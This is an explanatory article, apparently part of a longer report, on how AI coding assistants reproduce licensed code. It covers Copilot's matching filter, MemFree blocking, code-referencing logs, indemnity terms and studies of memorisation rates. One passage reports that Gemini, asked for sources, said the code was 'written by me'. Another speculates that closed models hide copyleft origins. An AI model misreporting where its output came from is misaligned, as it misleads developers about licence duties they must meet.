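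Ignoring whitespace handles changes in layout but not deleted comments, so a strict character match still misses some Type 1 clones. Renaming has a much larger effect. The longest run of characters that `thin_events` shares with its Type 2 copy, `space_readings`, is `in sorted(`, which is nine characters long without the space.

However, GitHub promised more than a strict match. Its description, as Ippolito and colleagues quoted it in 2022, included "matches or near matches", so the promise dates from the filter's first year, although *Preview* mentions only matching code. If the filter normalised names, as many clone detectors do, it would easily catch `space_readings`, but it would miss it if it tolerated only a stray character or two. GitHub did not define "near matches" in its answer to the question, and Ippolito and colleagues note that the exact mechanism was not public.

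GitHub estimated in 2022 that about 1% of suggestions might contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters from the training set. That is ten times the share that passed Ziegler's automatic selection. The minimum lengths are too similar to explain the gap, but other programming languages, a wider range of users or a newer model might. The employees in the trial each received about 1,150 Python suggestions a week on average, so at 1% each would have had eleven or twelve matches a week. Most would presumably have been boilerplate, as in the study, and the filter, if turned on, would have blocked those too.

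The filter also came to matter commercially. GitHub later tied its indemnity, a promise to protect business customers against legal claims, to its use.

### Davis's sparse-matrix code

In October 2022 Tim Davis, a professor of computer science at Texas A&M University, reported that Copilot had reproduced large parts of his code without attribution or licence. The code transposes a sparse matrix, meaning it swaps the rows and columns of a table of mostly zeros. It was public on GitHub under version 2.1 of the LGPL, a less restrictive licence than the GPL. According to DevClass, Davis typed only a short comment naming the operation, and Copilot's first suggestion closely matched his code and comments. Another developer got similar results, so Copilot was probably not just drawing on files on Davis's computer.

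This time the filter existed, and Davis said that he had set suggestions matching public code to "blocked". GitHub did not confirm this in its early replies. A member of the Copilot product team wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that he did not know how Davis's machine was set up. He suggested that similar code might have been open in the same project or might appear many times in public repositories, and he recommended turning the filter on. Slashdot's *How GitHub Copilot Could Steer Microsoft Into a Copyright Storm* also covered the case, but none of these accounts establishes whether the filter was working on Davis's machine.

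Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, said instead that the suggestion was "similar, but different" from Davis's code. That would explain how it passed a filter for exact matches of 150 characters, but GitHub was already promising to withhold near matches too. If the setting was on and the original was in the index, the filter missed a near match that Davis recognised at once and that included the original's comments.

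Graveley's answer also treats differences from the original code as a defence, but this is weak in a licence check because the matching comments point to copying, whatever else had changed. The courts must decide whether such a copy infringes. Clifford Chance's *Popular AI tool faces class action lawsuit* (2022) reported that GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI faced a lawsuit in California over Copilot by the end of 2022.

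### Blocking every exact match

Two possible remedies are a shorter minimum match length and a complete index. Ippolito and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a filter with a very short minimum and direct access to the training data. Their method, MemFree decoding, applies the filter while the model generates text instead of checking the finished output.

The researchers used models from the GPT-Neo family, whose public training dataset of 825 gigabytes was far too large to search before every token. They therefore entered runs of ten tokens from the dataset in a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which items have been entered without storing the items themselves. The table is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To enter a run, the program calculates seven hashes, each giving a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it calculates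 the same positions and checks their bits. If any bit is 0, the run is certainly not in the table. If all seven are 1, the run is almost certainly there, but the result can be a false positive because other entries may have set those bits.

The table's size depends on the accepted false-positive rate f. Each ten-token run needs −ln f / (ln 2)² bits, or 9.6 bits at a rate of 1%. To save space, the researchers entered only runs that occurred at least ten times, reasoning that models mostly memorise repeated text. The resulting table took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion runs at a 1% false-positive rate. A table of every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Speed is not an obstacle, since ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

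Each time the model is about to write a token, the program looks up the ten-token run that the token would complete. If the run is in the table, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The program doesn't recheck earlier runs, because it looked them up when the model wrote them.

To test this, the researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and let them write the next 50. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages verbatim without the block and only four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the table did not contain them.

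But some outputs were still close copies, and Ippolito and colleagues judged that a human reader would see some of them as substantially copied. After one forced substitution, the model can go straight back to the original text, and the program doesn't have to intervene again until the tenth token. Most of the outputs needed fewer than five substitutions in 50 tokens, and the models sometimes avoided an exact match with only a spelling error or a change of punctuation.

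They also counted near copies in the output of models without any block, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts have in common. They treated a score above 0.75 as memorisation. In the worst case, this found twice as many memorised passages as a search for exact copies. A check that recognised only exact copies of the whole passage would in that case find about half of the memorised passages. The researchers caution that the threshold may include some passages that were not memorised and miss some that were.

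These results come from a mix of code and other text, and many of the close copies that got past the block were lists of numbers, which matter little for licences. The models were also small by today's standards. More capable models are probably better at rephrasing, which would make the problem worse.

Blocking even shorter runs would block more ordinary phrases, and ten tokens are already only about one line of code. In a collection of summaries of American bills, 89% contained at least one run from the table, often part of a statute's name, so a model with this block could not have written those summaries word for word. Boilerplate would cause the same problem in code.

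Blocking during decoding also makes licence compliance harder to check, because it turns verbatim copies into near-verbatim ones. Ippolito and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with privacy, do not discuss this drawback. If the substitutions are as slight as those in the experiment, any duties to the original author may well remain, while a later scanner has less exact text to match. Copilot withholds the whole suggestion, which at least does not steer the model towards producing a disguised copy.

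Copilot's filter stopped the Quake routine when Ippolito and colleagues asked for it directly with blocking switched on. But they found that the deployed filter had the same general weakness, and near-verbatim copies of memorised code still reached the user. They told GitHub and OpenAI before submitting the paper. Their examples show that the filter misses some copies, but they did not measure its recall, and neither did Ziegler's study, which predates the filter.

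When the filter blocks a suggestion, Copilot also doesn't show the developer where the matching code came from. GitHub conceded in *Preview* that blocking "doesn't address all use cases". Its example was the standard line of JavaScript that starts a React application. The line appears in thousands of files under many different licences, but at 62 characters it is too short for the filter to block on its own. GitHub promised that in 2023 it would list the public repositories that contain matching code and let developers sort them by licence.

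## Assistants begin to show the source and licence (2023–2024)

GitHub kept its promise in August 2023, when it opened a private beta of code referencing. Copilot still compared suggestions with public code, but developers could now choose whether it withheld a matching suggestion, as before, or showed it with a list of the repositories that contained the same code and their licences. GitHub wrote that many developers had asked to see the matches. Some wanted to credit the author or study how others had solved the problem, and some preferred to install the library a fragment came from.

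Blocking also withholds code regardless of its licence, so the developer loses an MIT-licensed function, which they could have used by adding a notice, as well as one under the GPL. Referencing lets the developer decide, but they then have to read the list and know what the licences require.

GitHub later released code referencing for general use in Copilot's chat and code completions, starting with the Visual Studio Code editor. It also opened the lookup to other companies' tools through Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Protected Material Detection for Code now in Preview* (kenarcher, 2024) announced the Azure service on a Microsoft blog on 24 September.

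### From a suggestion to a log entry

GitHub's documentation includes a test that any Copilot user can run. The developer opens an empty JavaScript file and types `function fizzBuzz()` and a space. Fizz buzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts from 1 to 100 but prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Copilot suggests the rest of the function, and the developer presses Tab to accept it.

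Copilot checks the suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The surrounding code presumably matters most when Copilot suggests one line at a time. Every line of the `thin_events` function from the first section is far shorter than 150 characters, so checking each line alone would never find a match.

The index covers billions of files, and GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the lookup so that the developer doesn't notice a delay. GitHub doesn't describe the method, but anything slower than looking up stored fingerprints would probably take too long.

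If there is a match, Copilot logs it. GitHub's sample log entry, from the JetBrains family of code editors, records the time, the developer's file, the position of the accepted code and two matching files on GitHub. One is in a repository of programming exercises and has the licence entry "GPL-3.0". The other has the entry "NOASSERTION", meaning GitHub found no licence. Visual Studio Code prints "unknown" instead. The entry links to a particular saved version of each file.

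A developer who sees NOASSERTION still doesn't know the licence terms, though the label is easily misread as "no obligations". The repository may have a licence that GitHub's software didn't recognise. If it has no licence, copyright still applies, and by default nobody else has permission to copy the code.

Both of GitHub's announcements described a notification in the editor. For inline suggestions, which appear as the developer types, the current documentation describes only a log of matches. JetBrains users have to find the log file through the help menu and search it for a specific phrase, and by then the code is already in their project. Copilot's chat includes a link to any matches with its response, which makes them harder to overlook.

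### Limits of the lookup

The index leaves out private repositories and all code outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it may lack new code, and it may point to files that have since moved or disappeared. It may also lack code from repositories that their owners deleted before the last refresh. A model trained before the deletion can still reproduce that code, and the lookup then finds no match.

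Copilot's code referencing checks an inline suggestion only if the developer accepts it and leaves it unchanged. It doesn't check code that the developer wrote or pasted in. A near-verbatim copy can therefore go undetected if the model renames the variables before the lookup or the developer edits the suggestion.

GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. It almost never saw a match when Copilot was working in an existing application, but matches were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. GitHub attributes the difference to Copilot tailoring its suggestions to the code already present. But tailoring can include renaming, so a count of matches can't show whether Copilot copies less in existing applications or its copies there are harder to recognise.

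### When the listed licences conflict

GitHub also found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. People did much of that copying. GitHub cites research suggesting that up to 11% of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly without attribution. Another study found code from Android apps in Stack Overflow answers. A fragment can therefore move from an app to an answer, and then into many repositories, each with its own licence.

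Suppose Copilot reproduces `thin_events`, including its comment, and the log lists four files. The log gives their licences but not their history, so the developer opens each repository and looks up when the function first appeared.

| Repository | Licence in the log | Function first appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | MIT | 2019 |
| B | GPL-3.0 | 2015 |
| C | NOASSERTION | 2021 |
| D | MIT | 2020 |

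The dates suggest that an MIT notice, which a developer would add after reading only the first line of the log, may be wrong. If the owner of B wrote the function and the owners of A and D copied it, they had no right to offer it under MIT, and a notice naming A would credit the wrong person. If A and B belong to the same author, who released the function twice, the MIT terms are valid. The oldest file on the list may also be a copy of an original on another site or in a deleted repository.

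Following the strictest licence is sometimes enough. A developer who releases the whole program under version 3 of the GPL and keeps the MIT notices meets the conditions of A, B and D, because the MIT licence allows its code to be included in a GPL program. The developer cannot satisfy C, because it comes with no licence terms. If another file were under version 2 of the GPL only, no single release could satisfy both GPL versions, because each requires the whole program to be under its own terms. For a closed product, the practical options are to discard the suggestion and write the function independently, or to ask B's author for permission.

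This is a lot of work for nine lines of code, and few developers would do it for a match with hundreds of repositories. The list can also be a false alarm. GitHub's fizz buzz sample cites a GPL repository, although thousands of people must have written almost the same loop independently.

### Other assistants' checks

Several other companies document similar features. AWS's *Using code references* describes the reference log in Amazon Q Developer, formerly CodeWhisperer. Google Cloud describes citations in Gemini Code Assist. Tabnine's *Provenance and Attribution* covers a feature available to enterprise customers as a private preview. Microsoft documents the Azure check, which developers call from their own programs rather than through an assistant. The program sends a piece of code and receives a list of matching files and licences.

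| Check | Code in the index | What counts as a match | Block or report | Date of the index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | All public repositories on GitHub.com | Matching code, including about 150 characters of surrounding code | Either, depending on the setting | No date; GitHub refreshes it every few months |
| AWS: Q Developer | Not specified | Code "similar to publicly available code"; no minimum length | Reports by default in most editors; users can turn such suggestions off | Not given |
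| Google Cloud: Gemini Code Assist | Not specified | A direct quotation "at length"; no minimum length | Reports; a setting in some editors blocks | Not given |
| Tabnine | GitHub projects above a popularity threshold | At least 150 characters, over more than one line | Reports; an optional setting blocks non-permissive code | No date; Tabnine updates it about once a quarter |
| Microsoft: Azure check | Public GitHub repositories | A "significant portion" of the code, according to kenarcher | Block, report or off | 6 April 2023 |

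None of these documents gives a recall or false-positive rate, so a customer can compare the features but not how well they work. The terms "similar" and "at length" are too vague to show whether a check would catch `thin_events`, with or without renamed variables.

Only the Azure check has a dated index. It can't match code that reached GitHub after 6 April 2023, a gap of three and a half years by October 2026. In late 2024, Microsoft's *Quickstart* gave an even earlier date, 6 November 2021, although kenarcher had just announced a comparison with "all public GitHub repositories". Azure shares GitHub's lookup, but evidently not an equally fresh index. Microsoft's sample result also shows that a correct match may not identify the licence. The check finds a short program that moves a rectangle around a window in five repositories, and lists all five under NOASSERTION.

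Tabnine explains its method in the most detail. Its software computes hashes from a snippet and looks them up in a Bloom filter, the kind of compact table that Ippolito and colleagues used for MemFree. Only hashes that match the filter go to a service that retrieves the sources, so the code never leaves the customer's computers. The popularity threshold probably keeps many minor copies out of the results, but it also prevents Tabnine from matching a function whose only public copy is in an obscure project. Tabnine also writes on the same page that "GitHub is fully indexed", which is hard to reconcile with a threshold.

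Tabnine's launch announcement, *Feature enables engineering teams to reduce risk of IP infringement* (The Manila Times, 2024), goes further, claiming that Tabnine "reads code like a human" and also flags functional matches. The documentation is the better guide to what the feature detects. It describes a search for shared hashes and a minimum of 150 characters. That search could find renamed copies if Tabnine normalises names first, but it wouldn't recognise `spaced`, the Type 4 version of `thin_events`, as a functional match.

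Tabnine's command-line tool avoids one drawback of Copilot's blocking. When it removes code under a non-permissive licence, it shows the licence and the source repository. It lets permissively licensed code through with an attribution message but doesn't write that message into the file, so the developer has to add any notice the licence requires.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* says that AWS closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the editor plug-ins on 30 April 2027, and it directs customers to Kiro, a newer coding tool. Code references were on by default in most editors that Q Developer supported, but Kiro's *Code references* says they are off by default in Kiro. The setting that turns them on is called "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when the setting is off, as Q Developer does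 in AWS Lambda, but Kiro's documentation doesn't say so explicitly.

The table omits other widely used coding tools, such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but they may still have a check.

### Searching the training data itself

A match in any of these indexes shows that the code is public, but not that the model was trained on it. AWS and Kiro describe references as information about the source their tools "used to generate a recommendation", which a match alone can't establish. Better evidence is available for open models, whose developers publish the training data.

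The *BigCode Governance Card* (2023) says that BigCode, an open research project, developed tools to help credit programmers when a model outputs near-copies of its training data. BigCode's code model, StarCoder, was trained on data from a collection called The Stack, whose first version held 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code. Users can paste a suspicious line into a full-text search of StarCoder's training data to look for its source. The paper *The Stack* also introduces a tool that lets programmers check whether the collection contains their code. BigCode records where each item came from and requires anyone who uses the code to follow its original licence, including any attribution clause.

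*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for matching text in the training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The system compares each response with all of the model's training data, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow.

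Take a training text that consists only of "return the last kept item". Its sorted list has five entries:

1. item
2. kept item
3. last kept item
4. return the last kept item
5. the last kept item

If the model writes "the last kept value", the phrase belongs directly after entry 5 in alphabetical order. The entry that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always one of its neighbours in the list, so the program only has to look there. Here it finds a three-word match, "the last kept". It then repeats the search from the second word of the output and finds "last kept", which it drops because the longer match already contains it. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 comparisons would be enough for a single list of 4.6 trillion positions.

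Most responses contain many such matches, so OLMoTrace keeps only the most unusual, one for every 20 tokens of the response. To find them, it multiplies the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products. A match of two tokens that each make up a hundred-thousandth of the data (a product of one in ten billion) therefore ranks above a match of three tokens that each make up a hundredth (one in a million). The same rule would suit a licence check, since it ranks unusual names above boilerplate.

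Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations, and it took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens. That is fast enough for a chat, but hundreds of times longer than Copilot's time limit. OLMoTrace is also less suitable for code because a match may not continue past a full stop or a line break, so at best it can find a copied function only line by line.

Renaming also makes the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace and two other methods on fragments in which a program had replaced some of the recurring words with random strings. Each method had to find the fragment's source among 100,000 snippets. The score is the mean reciprocal rank: a method gets 1 for listing the true source first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over all fragments. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace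 scored 44%, winnowing 84%, and the researchers' own system 90%. Their system uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar snippets, then ranks them by shared winnowing fingerprints.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, since the other two scores apparently come from a mix in which half of the fragments were unchanged. But even with a score of 100% on the unchanged half, the researchers' system would need about 79% on the other half to average 90%, still far above OLMoTrace's 44%. The researchers attribute OLMoTrace's low score to the replaced names, each of which breaks an exact match into short pieces that many files share. OLMoTrace's rule about line breaks probably lowered the score too, if the researchers kept it.

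The renaming was also mild. The program considered only words of more than three characters that occurred more than twice in the fragment, and each had a one-in-five chance of being replaced. The fragments came from the collection rather than from a model, so each had a known source. The researchers left out Types 3 and 4 because a fragment that differs that much may combine many sources and so have no single correct one. Training data makes it possible to trace verbatim and renamed copies, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

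A match in OLMoTrace shows that the model's output and its training data contain the same text, which meets the definition of memorisation in the first section. It doesn't prove that a particular document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. The same line may occur in hundreds of training files, and a model can also produce a common line without having memorised any of them. Outsiders can't run such a search on a model whose developer keeps the training data private.

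### What the indemnities require

The filter's setting matters to many companies mainly because it affects indemnity. GitHub indemnifies business customers who block matching suggestions. When code referencing became generally available, GitHub extended this indemnity to Copilot Business and Enterprise customers who allow matches, provided that they "comply with cited licenses". However, the Microsoft training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* says that customers must set matching public code to "Block". Which rule applies depends on the contract, and a company that hasn't checked its contract is safer with blocking on.

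GitHub's announcement doesn't explain how to comply when the cited licences conflict or when the log shows NOASSERTION. In the example with four repositories, a company could follow the MIT terms of A and D and still violate the GPL terms of B, so relying on the indemnity there would be rash.

The indemnity also requires that the customer hasn't modified the suggestion, according to *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. Developers routinely rename variables and adjust suggestions to suit a project, so much of the code they ship may not qualify. The same post says that the filter did not yet cover Copilot's coding agent.

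As GitHub describes the first option, protection depends on whether the filter is on. The customer should therefore still be covered if the filter misses a near-verbatim copy and the developer leaves it unchanged, which is when the indemnity is most valuable.

Other companies attach different conditions to indemnity. AWS offers it only to paying users of Q Developer, although free users also have reference tracking and can suppress public code. Google Cloud accepts "certain responsibility" for copyright claims over output from the products it covers. Its general description of this commitment doesn't mention the citation setting and leaves the details to the service terms.

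An indemnity also can't change the licence. If a closed-source product contains a GPL function, GitHub may pay for the lawyers, but the GPL's terms still apply to the product.

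## How often models reproduce licensed code (2023–2026)

The value of a filter or an indemnity depends on how often the model copies. GitHub reports copying in fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions, but this figure includes only the copies its lookup can find. Outside researchers have tested many models and reported rates from 0% to 99%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the prompts they used and in what they counted as a copy.

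### Six identical lines

Yang and colleagues generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens with CodeParrot, using an empty prompt. They then used a clone detector called Simian to find runs of at least six lines that were identical to lines in the model's training data, about 5 million Python files. On average, about 57% of the outputs contained such a run. The outputs held 40,125 different runs, the longest of which was 53 lines.

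Many of the fragments matter little for licence compliance. In the sample of 381 that the researchers sorted by hand, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load libraries. (A fragment could belong to both groups.)

The rate also depends on how much the model writes. When the researchers raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the number of different fragments in 20,000 outputs rose from 26,420 to 61,787. A three-line suggestion can't contain a six-line match, so a rate per output is hard to interpret without the output length. A smaller version of CodeParrot, with 110 million parameters, copied in about 43% of its outputs, which suggests that larger models memorise more, although two sizes of one old model are weak evidence.

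The researchers ranked outputs from InCoder and StarCoder, two models in practical use, by how likely each output was to contain memorised text, then searched GitHub for the top 100 from each model. They found matching code for 81% of those from InCoder and 75% of those from StarCoder. Because the search covered only the most suspicious outputs, these percentages don't show how often the models reproduce code in ordinary use.

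### One match in 50 attempts

Yu, Wu and colleagues used prompts closer to what a developer types in *CODEIPPROMPT* (2023). They collected more than 4 million licensed GitHub repositories and took the opening lines of functions, with any accompanying comment, in five programming languages. Ten models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Copilot, then completed the functions.

The researchers scored the results with two plagiarism detectors, JPlag and Dolos (which compares syntax trees), and kept the higher score. Both tools normally compare whole files, so one copied function in a long file would score close to zero. To avoid this, the researchers first found the most similar part of the original file and scored only that. They treated a score above 0.5 as potential copying. Nine experienced programmers each judged 200 pairs of programs, and this threshold matched their judgments with precision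 and recall both above 90%. But the programmers were judging whether two programs looked alike, which doesn't establish that a model copied one of them.

The headline rates were 61% for GPT-4, 64% for Copilot, 75% for Codex and 99% for CodeParrot. Each is the chance that at least one of 50 generations scores above 0.5. If every draw has the same chance q and the draws are independent, then

1 − (1 − q)^50 = 0.61

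and q is about 1.9% for GPT-4. The same calculation gives 2.0% for Copilot and about 9% for CodeParrot. The rate for a single answer was probably lower still, because the researchers ran each prompt ten times and used the highest score.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) describes the 61% result as a probability of more than 50% that a model returns copyleft code when somebody asks for a function. That description omits the 50 attempts, so the 61% is easy to misread.

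Yu and colleagues also counted every reproduction of MIT or Apache code as an infringement, reasoning that the models took no measures to comply with the licence. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) object in *LiCoEval* that open-source licences allow reuse on conditions. They argue that a test should check whether the developer gets the information needed to meet those conditions.

### Ruling out coincidence

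Xu and colleagues looked for a standard for distinguishing copies from independent implementations. They borrowed the legal idea of "striking similarity", a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation.

They needed a model with public training data and chose WizardCoder, which has 15 billion parameters. From its training data they drew 10,000 Python functions. They drew another 10,000 from GPL and similarly licensed repositories that the training data excluded, and discarded any function that resembled something in it. WizardCoder then wrote the body of every function from the code that comes before it. Some of the unseen functions came out identical to the originals, so text similarity alone was not enough. The researchers settled on four conditions:

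- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is more than 3.
- The text similarity, taking the highest of three measures, is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

Of the 10,000 functions in the training data, 24 met all four conditions. None of the 10,000 unseen functions did.

The researchers had chosen the thresholds by looking at these results, so they repeated the test on 20,000 new functions with WizardCoder and a second model, Poro-34B. They found 33 matches, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers, who did not know where the code came from, examined the 33 pairs, and each ruled out independent creation for 32 on average.

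The false-positive rate may be higher in practice than in these tests. The researchers removed every unseen function that resembled the training data, including common functions that many programmers write the same way, and coincidental matches are most likely among those.

The standard also misses a lot of copying, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The body of `thin_events`, the function from the first section, has only eight lines including its comment, so even a perfect copy would not count. A copy of a 200-line function would not count either if the model left out or reworded the comments. The standard therefore gives a minimum figure, which covers only long, commented functions that the model reproduces verbatim or nearly so.

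### Naming the licence

With this standard, Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 4,187 Python functions that many projects had copied and whose files stated a licence. When a model's output met the standard, they asked the model for the licence and compared its answer with the real one. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Functions reproduced | Share of 4,187 | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
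| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codestral 22B | 91 | 2.17% | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 2.01% | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 1.12% | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 0.98% | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0.88% | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 0.48% | 95% of 20 | No cases |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | 0% | No cases | No cases |

A model could get respectable scores on permissive code by guessing. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark. If the reproduced functions have the same mix, a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would score about 84% on permissive code and zero on copyleft code, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result.

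The 14 models reproduced copyleft functions only 25 times in total, and the only two correct answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few cases, the difference between Claude and the other models could easily be due to chance. The overall result is still discouraging, because wrong answers about copyleft code are the most serious kind.

Copyleft functions made up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the reproductions. Some developers keep copyleft code out of the training data. StarCoder2's developers excluded it file by file, and the model reproduced none of it. Xu and colleagues also speculate that some closed models filter their output to avoid acknowledging copyleft sources.

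The order of the training text may explain some of the wrong answers. A licence notice comes before the code in a file, so the model gets much less practice at naming the notice for a given piece of code than at predicting the code that follows a notice. Xu and colleagues suggest placing the licence after the code in the training data, but nobody had yet tested this.

### When the class already matches

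A developer rarely asks for a function in isolation. Colombo and colleagues studied what happens when the surrounding code already matches a copyleft project. They took 7,347 Java methods of at least ten lines from 146 popular copyleft projects, in versions from before December 2020, so that GPT-4 Turbo could have seen them in training. The model wrote each method five times from its opening line and documentation comment. It then did the same with the rest of the original class in the prompt. (A class is a group of related methods and the data they work on.)

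The researchers compared each answer with the original using JPlag, whose syntactic tokens make renaming irrelevant, and treated a score above 0.7 as suspicious.

| What GPT-4 Turbo was given | Average of five attempts above 0.7 | Best of five attempts above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening line and comment | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same and the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Without the class, about 83% of the methods scored zero. Colombo and colleagues take this to mean that the generated code was significantly different from the original. But JPlag ignores matching runs shorter than its minimum length, so a thoroughly restructured copy would also score zero.

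Even ordinary context raised scores. The researchers took methods that had scored above 0.7 with the whole class in the prompt and retested them with only the class's getters and setters, short methods that read or change a single value. The share of tested methods averaging above 0.7 rose from 4.12% without the getters and setters to 9.66% with them. The tested methods were already known to be sensitive to context, so others may not show the same increase.

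Copies can accumulate as a result. A developer might ask for a method and accept a near copy of one from a GPL class. The accepted code becomes part of the next prompt, which now looks slightly more like the original class, so the model is more likely to reproduce that class's next method. Each further copy the developer accepts increases the resemblance. For a class of 20 methods, the low rate of 1.48% would give 0.3 copies on average, and the high rate of 9.73% would give about two. A real project would fall between these because the context matches only partly at first. Colombo and colleagues measured the two rates and the getters and setters, but they did not test a model writing a class one method at a time.

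A filter that checks each suggestion separately is poorly suited to detecting copying spread over several suggestions. Copilot's lookup adds only about 150 characters of surrounding code, so several short matches from the same class could each look trivial or be too short to count.

The rate may also be higher because the rest of a class shows which variables exist, which helper methods are available and how the author likes to write. A competent programmer who saw this would also produce something closer to the original without having read the missing method. Testing classes written after the model's training would have shown how much of the increase came from memory, but Colombo and colleagues did not do this. Xu and colleagues used unseen functions for this purpose.

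The same doubt applies to one of the examples, a method called `minimumBribes` that GPT-4 Turbo reproduced with a JPlag score of 1.0, including the message "Too chaotic". The original's comment begins "To solve this question", so the method looks like an answer to a programming exercise. The exercise may have prescribed the message, and many people may have published nearly the same solution.

Changing the temperature did not reduce copying much. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token, and at 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. Lowering it from 1 to 0 barely changed the average scores, with 1.89% of methods above the threshold instead of 1.48%. The best-of-five rate fell from 3.35% to 2.05%, presumably because five nearly identical attempts give fewer chances of a match. Raising the temperature to 2 reduced the number of methods with an average score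 above 0.7, those most at risk, from 84 to 63, but models usually write better code at low temperatures. The researchers also told the model not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that it showed no awareness of the problem.

### Asking an assistant for its sources

A developer who suspects a copy might ask the assistant where the code came from. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) tried this with Bing Copilot and Gemini, but could not get links from GPT-3.5, Llama 3 or GitHub Copilot's chat. They took their tasks from a set of 99 realistic queries, such as "aes encryption", in six programming languages, keeping only those with a known solution on the web.

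Gemini gave no links for about half of the queries until the researchers asked where they could find more information. When they asked for "the sources" instead, it often replied that the code was "written by me". After setting aside trivial snippets, two people examined each of the remaining 1,520 links and judged 66% of Bing Copilot's and 28% of Gemini's to be relevant.

Both assistants search for links after they have written the code, so the links don't show which training files influenced the output. A linked tutorial on encryption, for example, may be relevant to a request for encryption code but contain none of the lines that the assistant wrote.

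Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025), in *CodeGenLink*, added the missing comparison. Their tool, an extension for Copilot in Visual Studio Code, works in four steps:

1. It sends the generated code to a language model with web search and asks for related links.
2. It extracts the code from each page.
3. It compares that code with the generated code, using a clone detector, a measure of shared words or both, and drops links below a threshold the developer sets.
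4. It looks for a licence in the repository's metadata or licence file, in the website's general terms, or in the text of the page.

Unlike Copilot's code referencing, the tool can find sources outside GitHub, such as Stack Overflow answers. It also works on any code the developer selects, including code someone has already edited.

The researchers tested it on 201 Java and Python tasks. Before filtering, the search found 541 links, and the two people who checked them considered 43 highly relevant. Those 43 belonged to 37 of the generated snippets, so the search found no likely origin for most snippets. In the first set of tasks, 88% of the links that remained after filtering by clones were correct when at least half of the generated lines had to match, and all were correct when the minimum was 80%. The corresponding figures for filtering by shared words were 58% and 81%.

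The tool found licences for 240 of the links (about 44%), but 17 were wrong, often because it had picked up the web page's terms instead of the code's. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence. The researchers did not measure recall, so an empty result doesn't show that the code wasn't copied. A match doesn't prove copying either, because the code on the web page may have come from a model.

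### How the criterion sets the rate

Open Source For You's *FOSSA–SCANOSS Partnership Brings Snippet-Level Open Source Compliance To AI Code* cites a Software Transparency Foundation figure that between 1% and 5% of model-written code was highly similar to existing open source. Under looser similarity measures, up to about 30% overlapped with it to some degree.

The figures probably come from a study by Oscar Goñi, a professor in Argentina who heads the foundation's academic programme. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) announces his talk on the study, which compared model output with open-source code using the platform of SCANOSS, a company that makes a snippet scanner. According to SFSCON's *Does using AI code assistants involve OSS plagiarism risk?* (2025), the reference collection belongs to the foundation, and the colleague who presented the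 study at SFSCON works for both the foundation and SCANOSS. A scanner company has an interest in a high number, so outsiders should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it. Neither announcement gives the percentages, models or thresholds. Both say that similarity may be more common than earlier work indicated when the comparison covers a broader collection of code, so the size of the index also affects the rate.

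Strict and loose measures of copying could plausibly differ sixfold or more. In Colombo and colleagues' first run, 0.16% of the methods had an average score of 1.0, meaning that all five attempts matched the original token for token. At least one attempt scored above 0.7 for 3.35% of the methods, 21 times as many, based on the same answers from the same model. Colombo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ciniselli and colleagues, where about 10% of the predictions from a small model trained on Java were Type 1 clones of training code and around 80% were Type 2.

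| Study | Model | Prompt | What counts as a copy | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
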